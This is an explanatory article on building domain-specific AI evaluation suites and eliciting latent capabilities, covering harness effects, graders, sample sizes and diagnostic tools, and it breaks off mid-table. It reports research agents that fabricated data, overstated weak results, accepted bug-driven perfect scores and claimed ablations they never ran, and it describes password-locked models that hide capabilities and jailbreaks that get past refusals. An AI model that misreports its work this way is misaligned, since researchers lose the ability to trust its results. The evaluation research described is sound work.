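# Domain-specific evaluation suites: eliciting latent AI capabilities and influencing which ones are developed

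## What latent capability means and why general benchmarks miss it

A domain-specific evaluation suite is a set of tasks from one field, such as tax law or organic chemistry, and a way to score an AI model's attempts. AI developers, governments and outside researchers build these suites to find out what a model can do in that field. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. Ordinary use is a poor guide to what it can do, because it may fail at a task when someone simply asks but succeed with a different prompt (the text given to the model), a few tools or more attempts. Suites also affect what later models can do, because developers train on similar tasks and use scores to decide what to work on.

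CORE-Bench Hard, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce published research. The model gets the code behind a scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In late 2025 the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI models hosted at Princeton, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on this test with its own control program, CORE-Agent, and the model scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model on the same tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%, as the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). The Claude Code run also cost less, at $87 against $169 for the whole test, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. With a third, general-purpose control program, the model scored 33%, according to its results page, *Claude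 Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

Carlini also found problems in the scoring, and when the team checked and corrected them, the Claude Code result rose to 95%. That increase came from fixing the test, so the fair comparison is 42% against 78%. Claude Code is not better for every model, since an older one, Opus 4.1, scored almost 10 points lower with it than with CORE-Agent.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

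A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, uses this standard distinction. Capability evaluations measure performance on tasks, and propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model that could write working malware but refuses almost every request for it has the capability and a low propensity. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero. To measure the upper bound of a capability, evaluators may therefore need to adjust their prompts between runs to get fewer refusals.

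A latent capability is something a model does not do by default but that people can get it to do with little added information. Elicitation is any method that brings out a capability the model already has, such as a better prompt, tools, repeated attempts or a small amount of further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Official definitions are a little looser. The International Network writes of "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities, and enhancing abilities can amount to teaching new ones.

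The definition depends heavily on what counts as "little added information". *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers an informal test. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative range of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. A prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not, because success would then show only that the model can look words up. This test covers only prompts, whereas *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) also counts skills that surface through fine-tuning, and *Bits That Count*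 (2026) separates eliciting from teaching by how much the model learns.

There is some direct evidence that a model can have a skill before any request brings it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which they had never seen. Partway through training, the researchers could produce the missing picture by changing values inside the model, but the plain request worked only substantially later. They compare this to a bilingual person who normally speaks one language and needs a reason to use the other. The experiment used tiny images and few concepts, and the researchers hypothesize that the finding extends to generative models in general.

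### The parts of a test, and the stages of training

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing models. An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with graders, chosen to measure ability in one domain, so some benchmarks are suites and others cover dozens of fields. In CORE-Bench, each task is one paper with its questions. A grader scores each attempt. In CORE-Bench it is a program that compares the model's numbers with the results of three manual runs, but in other fields it may be a rubric or a second model used as a judge.

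The environment is the set of files, tools and simulated software in which the model works. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the program around the model, such as CORE-Agent or Claude Code, that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. Changing the environment alone can affect results. Anthropic ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, under six limits on computing resources. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, partly because a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt under a strict limit.

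Developers train the model itself in stages. In pretraining, which takes a lot of computation, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples, often to bring out particular skills or habits. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Pretraining text comes from both experts and beginners, so a base model learns good and bad ways of doing the same thing. Which way the model uses depends on the prompt and on post-training.

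### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's default score on a task and the best score that elicitation reaches. To judge a single method, researchers can ask how much of the gap it closes:

fraction recovered = (elicited − default) / (ceiling − default)

Suppose a model scores 20% by default, and the best score that any elicitation could reach, the ceiling, is 60%. The gap is 40 percentage points. A method that raises the model's score to 50% recovers (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75 of the gap.

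The weak point is the ceiling, which nobody observes directly. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since an undiscovered prompt may elicit it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities from models long after release. If someone later gets the model in the example to score 80%, the method that seemed to recover three quarters of the gap turns out to have recovered half, even though neither the method nor the model has changed. The estimated ceiling can also be too high if someone tunes prompts so closely to the test that the gain would vanish on new tasks. Grader errors also cap the score, as the 17 points of corrections on CORE-Bench showed.

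Greenblatt and colleagues got around the problem by training models to hide a capability, answering like a much weaker model unless a password appeared in the prompt. The score with the password served as a known ceiling. Ordinary models have no password that would reveal such a ceiling. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, sets a more modest target, the capabilities that are likely to be accessible "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Evaluators must judge what is plausible by considering budgets and who might try to enhance the model.

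The measured gain also depends on which harness counts as the default. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by about 44 points over the general-purpose harness and about 36 points over CORE-Agent.

### What a general benchmark leaves out

The simplest reason a general benchmark misses a domain capability is that it has few or no questions from the domain. If 10 of a test's 1,000 questions concern tax law, a model that goes from 2 to 8 correct answers on those becomes far more useful to a tax lawyer, but the improvement adds only 0.6 percentage points to its total score. Scoring the 10 questions separately gives an imprecise estimate. For a model that gets half of such questions right in the long run, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. The questions may also cover the wrong part of the field. *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer from the Aspen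 Institute's Aspen Digital programme, gives the example of two chemistry benchmarks, one on the predictions of chemical models and the other a questionnaire about lab safety.

Benchmarks also usually use one fixed form of prompt for each question to make results comparable, and a form that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and gave all the versions to 13 models. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, with gains and losses mostly cancelling out. In some cases, a model could answer an extra 30% of the questions under at least one wording.

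That 30% probably overestimates latent knowledge, because adding wordings can only raise the count and some of the extra hits will be luck. Faghih and colleagues had seven models reword questions from part of a factual benchmark before answering them, and six improved slightly. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which suggests that much of the change came from guessing more often.

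Many general benchmarks also allow no tools and only one attempt. Without tools, they mostly test recall in fields where professionals rely on databases or compilers. A single attempt can also miss tasks that the model would solve on another try. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance, pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real figure is usually lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and an average of 20% often means that it nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others. The extra successes are also useful only if someone can identify them. A programmer can run the code, but a historian with ten accounts of the same event has no such check.

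Finally, a single average can hide very uneven performance. Many AI models for dermatology score highly on a standard collection of skin images. But Aspen Digital notes that popular models performed significantly worse on darker skin when researchers tested them on a different benchmark that reports results by skin tone.

### Measuring the gains in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into computing power. They take a model trained with compute C, add an improvement such as a new prompt or tool, and measure the score. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach that score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent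 gain. A gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute would.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had to settle for lower bounds from published results. For example, the developers of Toolformer fine-tuned a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, which took about 0.1% of its original training compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, so the gain was more than 20. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, needed no training and gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, though less elsewhere. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues had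 little confidence in any single estimate, and they warned against reading a gain of 5 as a model five times as good. More pretraining also tends to improve a model at nearly everything, which a tool like a calculator does not.

Those figures are old, and later measurements cover different techniques. METR (2024) roughly estimated how much OpenAI's post-training, and then modest further elicitation, improved agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, applied the compute-equivalent gain to reasoning models, which use RL to learn to work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for earlier OpenAI models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. The central estimate was a gain of about 10 times, with a range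 from 1 to 100, and data from Claude models suggested that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. Around a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain. The method cannot show how much of the improvement was already latent in the earlier model. Epoch AI lists the rate of progress in post-training among the big open problems in the study of AI software.

The evidence on harnesses conflicts. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data in 2026 and found that, in the strongest cases, changing the harness made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper to reach. On one benchmark, the same change helped some models and hurt others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points, but the amount of text the models processed per solved task differed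 by up to 40 times. METR (2026) measured how long a task Opus 4.5 could complete and found no clear benefit from Claude Code, although the same model had gained 36 points from it on CORE-Bench. Claude Code beat ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, in 50.7% of METR's statistical resamples.

One of the leaderboard team's guesses about CORE-Bench would fit both results. CORE-Agent's low-level instructions worked well for weaker models but may have hindered a stronger one. If so, a good part of the 36 points came from removing a hindrance that METR's simple loop didn't have.

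## Building an evaluation suite for one domain

A team that wants to know how good a model is in one field usually has to write its own tasks. For example, a suite might measure how well models assist with interpretability research, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. "Assisting" could mean explaining papers, writing code or working out what part of a network does. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another, so the team has to choose what to measure before it writes any tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness.

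### Mapping the work and finding the failures

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests breaking the work into steps and deciding which ones matter most. In a common kind of interpretability project, the researcher starts with a model behaviour, such as adding three numbers, and finds the circuit, meaning the parts of the model that produce it. The researcher then forms a hypothesis about what each part does and tests it by changing the part's activity and watching the output. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software has made finding circuits much more efficient, but people still do most of the explaining. Explanation is therefore a sensible step to test first.

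The team then needs to know where models fail at this step. BlueDot Impact recommends giving a model a finished project to reproduce and noting where it gets stuck. It also recommends asking researchers to log, for a couple of weeks, every time an AI tool fails them or slows them down. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* is close to such a log. It describes failures in the company's interpretability research that a quiz on the subject would not catch: agents sometimes made up data when a bug blocked the real data, described weak results as meaningful, and accepted a perfect score that came from an error in their own code.

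Finished projects are good for finding failures but risky as test questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those of human experts on six published circuit analyses. The agent looked competitive, but when the researchers asked Claude about the best-known circuit, it listed the parts and their roles from memory. The agent didn't rely on memory alone, because accuracy fell substantially once the researchers replaced more than about 70% of the experimental signal with scrambled results. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier work had described one part of a model as attending to the previous word, but the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary text samples.

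### One task and its rubric

A task needs a definite success condition, so somebody has to know the right answer. Khan and colleagues met this requirement by building models whose workings they already knew. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 163 parts to explain. A compiler produced each transformer from a short program. Further training made the transformer's internal numbers look more like an ordinary model's but kept each part's job the same, so anyone with the program can look up what each part does.

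In plain words, one of the tasks goes like this:

> Here are five inputs and the model's outputs. For example, the input "c, x, a" gives "0, 1/2, 1/3". Two parts of the model produce this behaviour: the MLP in the first layer, which processes each position separately, and an attention head in the second layer, which moves information between positions. Run experiments on the model. Then label each part as an indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner, and describe what each part does here and what the whole model computes.

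The model computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". The MLP marks each "x", and the attention head averages the marks. A rubric for the task could look like this:

| Item | What earns the marks | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| MLP label | "Indicator" | 0 or 1 |
| Attention head label | "Aggregator" | 0 or 1 |
| MLP description | 2 for marking whether the current symbol is "x"; 1 if the answer has this but adds a false detail, such as that the MLP also counts them | 0–2 |
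| Attention head description | 2 for averaging the marks over the positions so far; 1 for combining earlier positions in the wrong way | 0–2 |
| Whole model | The running fraction of "x" | 0 or 1 |
| Evidence | The agent ran an experiment that could have proved its description wrong, and reported the result correctly | 0 or 1 |

The first five rows follow Khan and colleagues' scoring, but the wording for partial marks is invented. The evidence row is an addition. It may be worth having because, without it, a lucky guess can get the same marks as a proper experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code with no set procedure. It tested its explanation by changing the activity of part of the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the whole model's task as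 often as the researchers' own agent, HyVE, whose procedure includes such a test.

A suitable experiment would swap the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another symbol. If the MLP marks each "x", the model's answer should shift as though the two symbols had changed places. The grader should look for this experiment in the code and its output, not in the agent's write-up. A talk on *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove part of a model to see what changes, when their code showed they had not.

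### Choosing and checking the grader

The label rows need only an exact-match check, which is consistent and takes little effort. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching at least in part. But the resulting scores can overstate ability. "Mapper" is the right label for 72 of the 163 parts in AgenticInterpBench, so a program that always answers "mapper" would score 44%. HyVE running on Qwen-3-Coder, the weakest of the four models tested, got 67% of labels right but identified the whole model's task only 25% of the time.

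For coding tasks, the team can write unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code on known inputs and check the results. A test might confirm that a function replaces one attention head's output and leaves the others unchanged. Unit tests accept any solution that works, but they only catch the errors their author thought of.

A person or a model has to judge free-text descriptions. Khan and colleagues used two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the lower of their two marks. Both were also among the models under test, and models can favour their own answers, so using the lower mark meant that neither could get a high mark from its own judgement alone. Two people also marked the answers to 10 tasks without knowing which model had written them. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.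 The two people reached 0.83 on the part descriptions and 0.96 on the whole-model descriptions. Agreement between the model judges and the people was also good, at 0.76 and 0.80 respectively, though these results rest on only 17 parts.

It also helps to test the grader on answers of known quality. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* examines automatic explanations of features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that often correspond to a concept. The researchers checked 50 of these explanations by hand and found that 38% had problems, such as being wrong, unreadable, or too broad or narrow. Yet when human experts wrote explanations with a full set of tools, the automatic grader scored them below the automatic ones. The grader was probably missing much of what makes an explanation good, though the experts' explanations may have been worse.

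The choice of measure can change an evaluation's conclusion. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese, among 131,072 candidates in a Gemma model. The best agent scored 92.91 on how well the feature separated texts about the concept from similar texts, close to the expert reference's 98.92, which makes the task look nearly solved. But the best agent scored only 31.47, against the expert reference's 57.75, on how far boosting the feature pushed the model's own writing towards the concept.

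### Blind experts, difficulty and the held-out set

Before using the tasks, the team should have experts attempt them with the same materials as the model and without seeing the answers. If two experts agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree, the task may be ambiguous. These attempts also provide a human baseline, which only 32% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reported. The baseline means little if experts are scored against their own answers. In SAEScientist-Bench, for example, the expert reference scores exactly 100 on one of the three measures because that measure compares every feature with the expert's own choice.

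Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei describes giving up on the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions because, when GPT-4's answer differed from the key, the error had become more likely to be in the key.

The tasks should range from ones that current models often solve to ones they can't yet solve. A task that every model solves, or that none does, doesn't help to compare them. BlueDot Impact advises making tasks too difficult rather than too easy, since models improve. But a suite on which every model scores zero isn't useful today, and RL on the tasks would need at least some successes.

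Size is one way to vary difficulty. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have between 1 and 10 parts and average just under 2. Khan and colleagues also tried a 10-part circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, and the ranking changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 parts correctly, GPT-5.4 explained 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only 1, although Gemini had given the best explanations on the small circuits. This is a single circuit, but the result is a good reason to include some tasks from ordinary models, even though the correct answers to those tasks are less certain.

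The team should set aside a test set before anyone starts tuning prompts. Tasks from the same circuit, or from near-copies of one program, should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the held-out score partly measures familiarity with the tasks used for tuning. Wei relays the computer scientist Chris Manning's suggestion to publish one test set and keep another private. A model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it.

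Keeping the answers out of training data takes care. Khan and colleagues left out two tasks based on the famous circuit that Claude had memorized. Tan and colleagues hid the texts used for scoring and cut off the agents' network access. The compiled circuits have a further advantage, since the team can write new programs if the old ones leak.

### Construct validity and the criticism of GPQA

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability a test is supposed to measure. It can suffer when developers use a benchmark for something other than its original purpose, as they have with GPQA. The benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. GPQA was designed for studying how people can supervise AI systems on questions that are hard to check, but when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it listed a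 GPQA score of 87% under "graduate-level reasoning".

Anka Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, thinks this inference is far too broad. The questions cover only three fields, all of them are multiple choice, and a model doesn't necessarily have to reason to answer them. One reader might take the 87% to mean that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework, but these claims need very different evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) makes the same criticism of claims of general reasoning that rest on exam questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of olympiad problems, which leave out much of what expert mathematicians do.

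A GPQA score is still good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice science questions. It is probably also some evidence of other abilities, because scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across fields, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes. But that correlation is a problem for anyone who wants to measure one particular skill. The agents' ranking on SAEScientist-Bench had a correlation of 0.8 with their ranking on a general index of ability. This could be because interpretability research depends on general ability, or because the tasks measure little besides general ability. One way to find out would be to test whether the benchmark is a better predictor than the general index of how much a model helps working researchers.

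A score can also depend on skills that the team didn't mean to test. Human raters judged that GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments in Khan and colleagues' study, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those failures should count if the suite is supposed to measure useful help, but they make GPT-5.4's score too low if it is supposed to measure scientific judgement. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, so that readers can tell which one is lowering a model's score.

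Wei has a different idea of success: a benchmark succeeds if researchers trust it and use it in breakthrough papers. He lists seven common mistakes:

- too few examples, when there should be at least 1,000
- errors in the questions or answers
- too much complexity, especially the lack of a single headline number
- too much work to run
- tasks that researchers don't find meaningful
- unreliable grading
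- scores that reach the maximum too quickly

These are mostly about whether people will use the test, and a popular test can still measure the wrong thing. For instance, Wei calls GPQA a good evaluation but complains that its scores fluctuate with the prompt. His advice also conflicts a little with Bean and colleagues, who want separate scores for separate skills. The interpretability suite can do both by counting a task as solved only if every row gets full marks, and publishing the row scores underneath. Wei says a specialist suite should above all test what experts in the field value. He also warns against expecting too much attention, since his own benchmark of tissue images got about 40 citations.

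### How many tasks are enough

Suppose that the suite has 100 tasks and a model solves 30 of them. If the tasks are a random sample from all those the team could have written, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is about 30% ± 9 points, or 21% to 39%. To halve that margin, the team would need 400 tasks.

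Now suppose that a second model solves 40. Its standard error is 4.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.9²), or 6.7 points. The gap is therefore 10 ± 13 points, which is compatible with no difference at all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models task by task, which takes account of the fact that they usually find the same tasks hard. If r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error becomes

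√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.5, this is 4.7 points and the gap is 10 ± 9.3, just enough to exclude zero. The comparison requires no extra testing, but the team has to keep the result for each task, not just the totals.

Smaller gaps need many more tasks. Miller calculates that it takes about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, even if the models' scores have no random variation between attempts. In another of his examples, with 198 questions and one attempt at each, the smallest difference that a team could reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten attempts at each question reduce this to 7.5. The variance of the average score is

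(variance between tasks + variance within a task/K)/n

where K is the number of attempts at each task. More attempts shrink the second term but do nothing about the first, which comes from the choice of tasks.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, after accounting for the grouping by passage. The 163 parts in AgenticInterpBench come from 84 circuits, and an agent that misunderstands a circuit will probably get several of its parts wrong, so it's safer to treat the circuits as the sample.

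Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the whole model's task in 83% of circuits and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75%. With 84 circuits, the margin on that 8-point gap is about ±12 points, or ±9 if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, so Gemini's lead could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues repeated some of the runs and saw the same broad pattern, but repeats on the same circuits don't show what would happen on new ones. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

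### Finding the missing skills: GoalCover and CRAFT

A team can see from a low score that a model is weak, but not what to do about it. Two recent tools are designed to identify the missing skills. GoalCover, a Microsoft tool described in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), looks for gaps in a training dataset before anyone trains on it. A language model first asks the user about their goal and splits it into subgoals. A model then scores every training example against every subgoal from 0 to 1 and explains each score. Where the average score is low, the tool summarises the explanations into a description of what is missing, and it can generate new examples to fill the gap.

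To test the detection step, the researchers deleted examples containing certain keywords from datasets of medical questions, summaries of US bills, and code. In all six trials, the score for the matching subgoal fell the most. They report average falls of 25.6% for the targeted subgoals and 2.1% for the others, although the six targeted falls they list average about 32%. One of the six, a 91% fall after they removed bills about health, raises the average a lot. Some of the others were tiny in absolute terms, such as a fall from 0.068 to 0.050 for cardiology. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers supplied the subgoals themselves and removing every mention of the heart from a dataset leaves an obvious gap in cardiology.

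In the more useful experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-3-14B to summarise financial reports and had another model score the summaries from 1 to 5. The untrained model scored 3.21. Training on 9,216 unfiltered examples raised this to 3.77, but training on just 4,375 selected by GoalCover raised it to 4.12. Adding 2,209 generated examples to the selected ones gave the best score, 4.20. The benefit of selection looks real, since it appeared in all ten categories of report that were checked. The benefit of the generated examples is less clear, since they improved on selection alone in only one category. The experiment also covers only one model and one training method.

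*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's failures instead. It took about 20,000 rubric items from a set of finance and law questions and used a language model to describe the skill that each item tests. It then grouped similar skills into a tree, with broad skills at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. The model under study answered the questions, a judge marked each item as a pass or fail, and CRAFT picked out the branches with the lowest pass rates. These branches can be a mix of broad and narrow skills, but each must contain more than 30 rubric items. To make training data, a language model wrote 40 new prompts for each weak skill and a teacher model answered them.

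The researchers compared CRAFT with EvalTree, which groups whole questions rather than rubric items, and with a random selection of questions from the same field. All three had a budget of about 1,000 training examples. The table gives the average post-training scores on six finance and seven law benchmarks that were not used in the diagnosis.

| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Law: random | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT |
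|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT had the best average in seven of the eight comparisons, but only the finance gains for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are large. Several of the other gains are around a point, and CRAFT did worse on some individual benchmarks. On FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, Qwen3-8B scored 12.7 after training on data chosen by CRAFT and 21.8 after training on randomly chosen data. The reported margins reflect variation across repeated answers from the same trained model, not across repeated training runs. The results also compare only the three ways of choosing data with each other, so they don't show how much any of them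 improved on the original model.

The interpretability suite is small for this kind of diagnosis. Its 100 tasks have six rubric rows each, and those 600 items are enough for fewer than 20 separate skills at CRAFT's minimum. The suite could still distinguish a model that misreads what attention heads do from one that never tests its explanations. But any task used to choose the training data is no longer held out, so the team would need new circuits to test whether the training worked.

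## Methods for eliciting the best performance a model can give

When a model gets a low score on a suite, evaluators have five main ways to find out whether it can do better. They are, roughly from weakest to strongest, better prompts, tools and a better harness, more thinking time and repeated attempts, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. The first three don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who can use the model can try them. The last two do, so they require a copy of the weights or a developer's fine-tuning service. The order isn't strict, since changing only the harness added about 30 points on ARC-AGI-3, a recent benchmark made of puzzle games.

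### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt is easy to change. An evaluator can describe the task more fully, ask for a particular procedure, or add a few worked examples that show the expected format and standard. Some systems also allow prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. These methods change only the text the model continues, but they can affect its performance a lot. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, though presumably those models could have given everyone the better answers.

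Nobody has a systematic way to search through possible prompts, so the best known prompt gives only a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. Safety training makes this problem worse, because many techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge only hide it, and people regularly discover new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. A prompt can also supply the capability that the test is supposed to measure, if its worked examples contain the method.

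### Tools and the harness

Tools and a harness take some programming to set up. In its guidelines, METR recommends giving the model at least room to reason in writing, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to handle tasks too long to take in at once. A harness changes what the model sees and can do at each step, so a bad one can make a good model appear much less capable than it is. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked because it wasn't shown how much of its budget was left.

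The clearest current example is ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so 70% doesn't mean that it solved 70% of the games. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to the *Results* table of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. It did so with a "provider adapter" (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard harness it scored 70.3% (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

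The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The adapter instead uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. It uses two such features for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what they do, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

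The first setting is retained reasoning. OpenAI's models reason in private text before they act, and the official harness discarded this text after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The second setting is compaction. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the official harness dropped the oldest messages, whereas OpenAI's version summarised the conversation. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

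OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger gain in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. On games the model solved both ways, it also processed roughly half as much text with the adapter.

The gain counts as elicitation if the question is how well the model can play the games. The adapter contains no information about the games, it doesn't change the weights, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In Greenblatt and colleagues' translation example, the adapter would be closer to an instruction to imitate a translator than to a dictionary.

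But the standard harness also tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, a job the adapter takes over. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do this, and it wants a common interface so that it can compare developers fairly. As a measure of that ability, 70.3% is the relevant score, and the adapter is outside help. ARC Prize now reports both results. The choice of setup can change which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. In ARC Prize's results table, where Fable's score is presumably also from an adapter, Fable is slightly behind, at 97.7% to Astra's 100%.

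A third harness, PRO-LONG, is harder to classify. It let GPT-6 Astra run code, and the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. These tools are evidence of what the model can do. But the people who set the human baseline could not run code, and ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

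### More thinking and more attempts

Many recent models have a setting for how long they reason before acting. More reasoning requires no new data and no access to the weights, only a model that has learned to use the extra time and someone to pay for it. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
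| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
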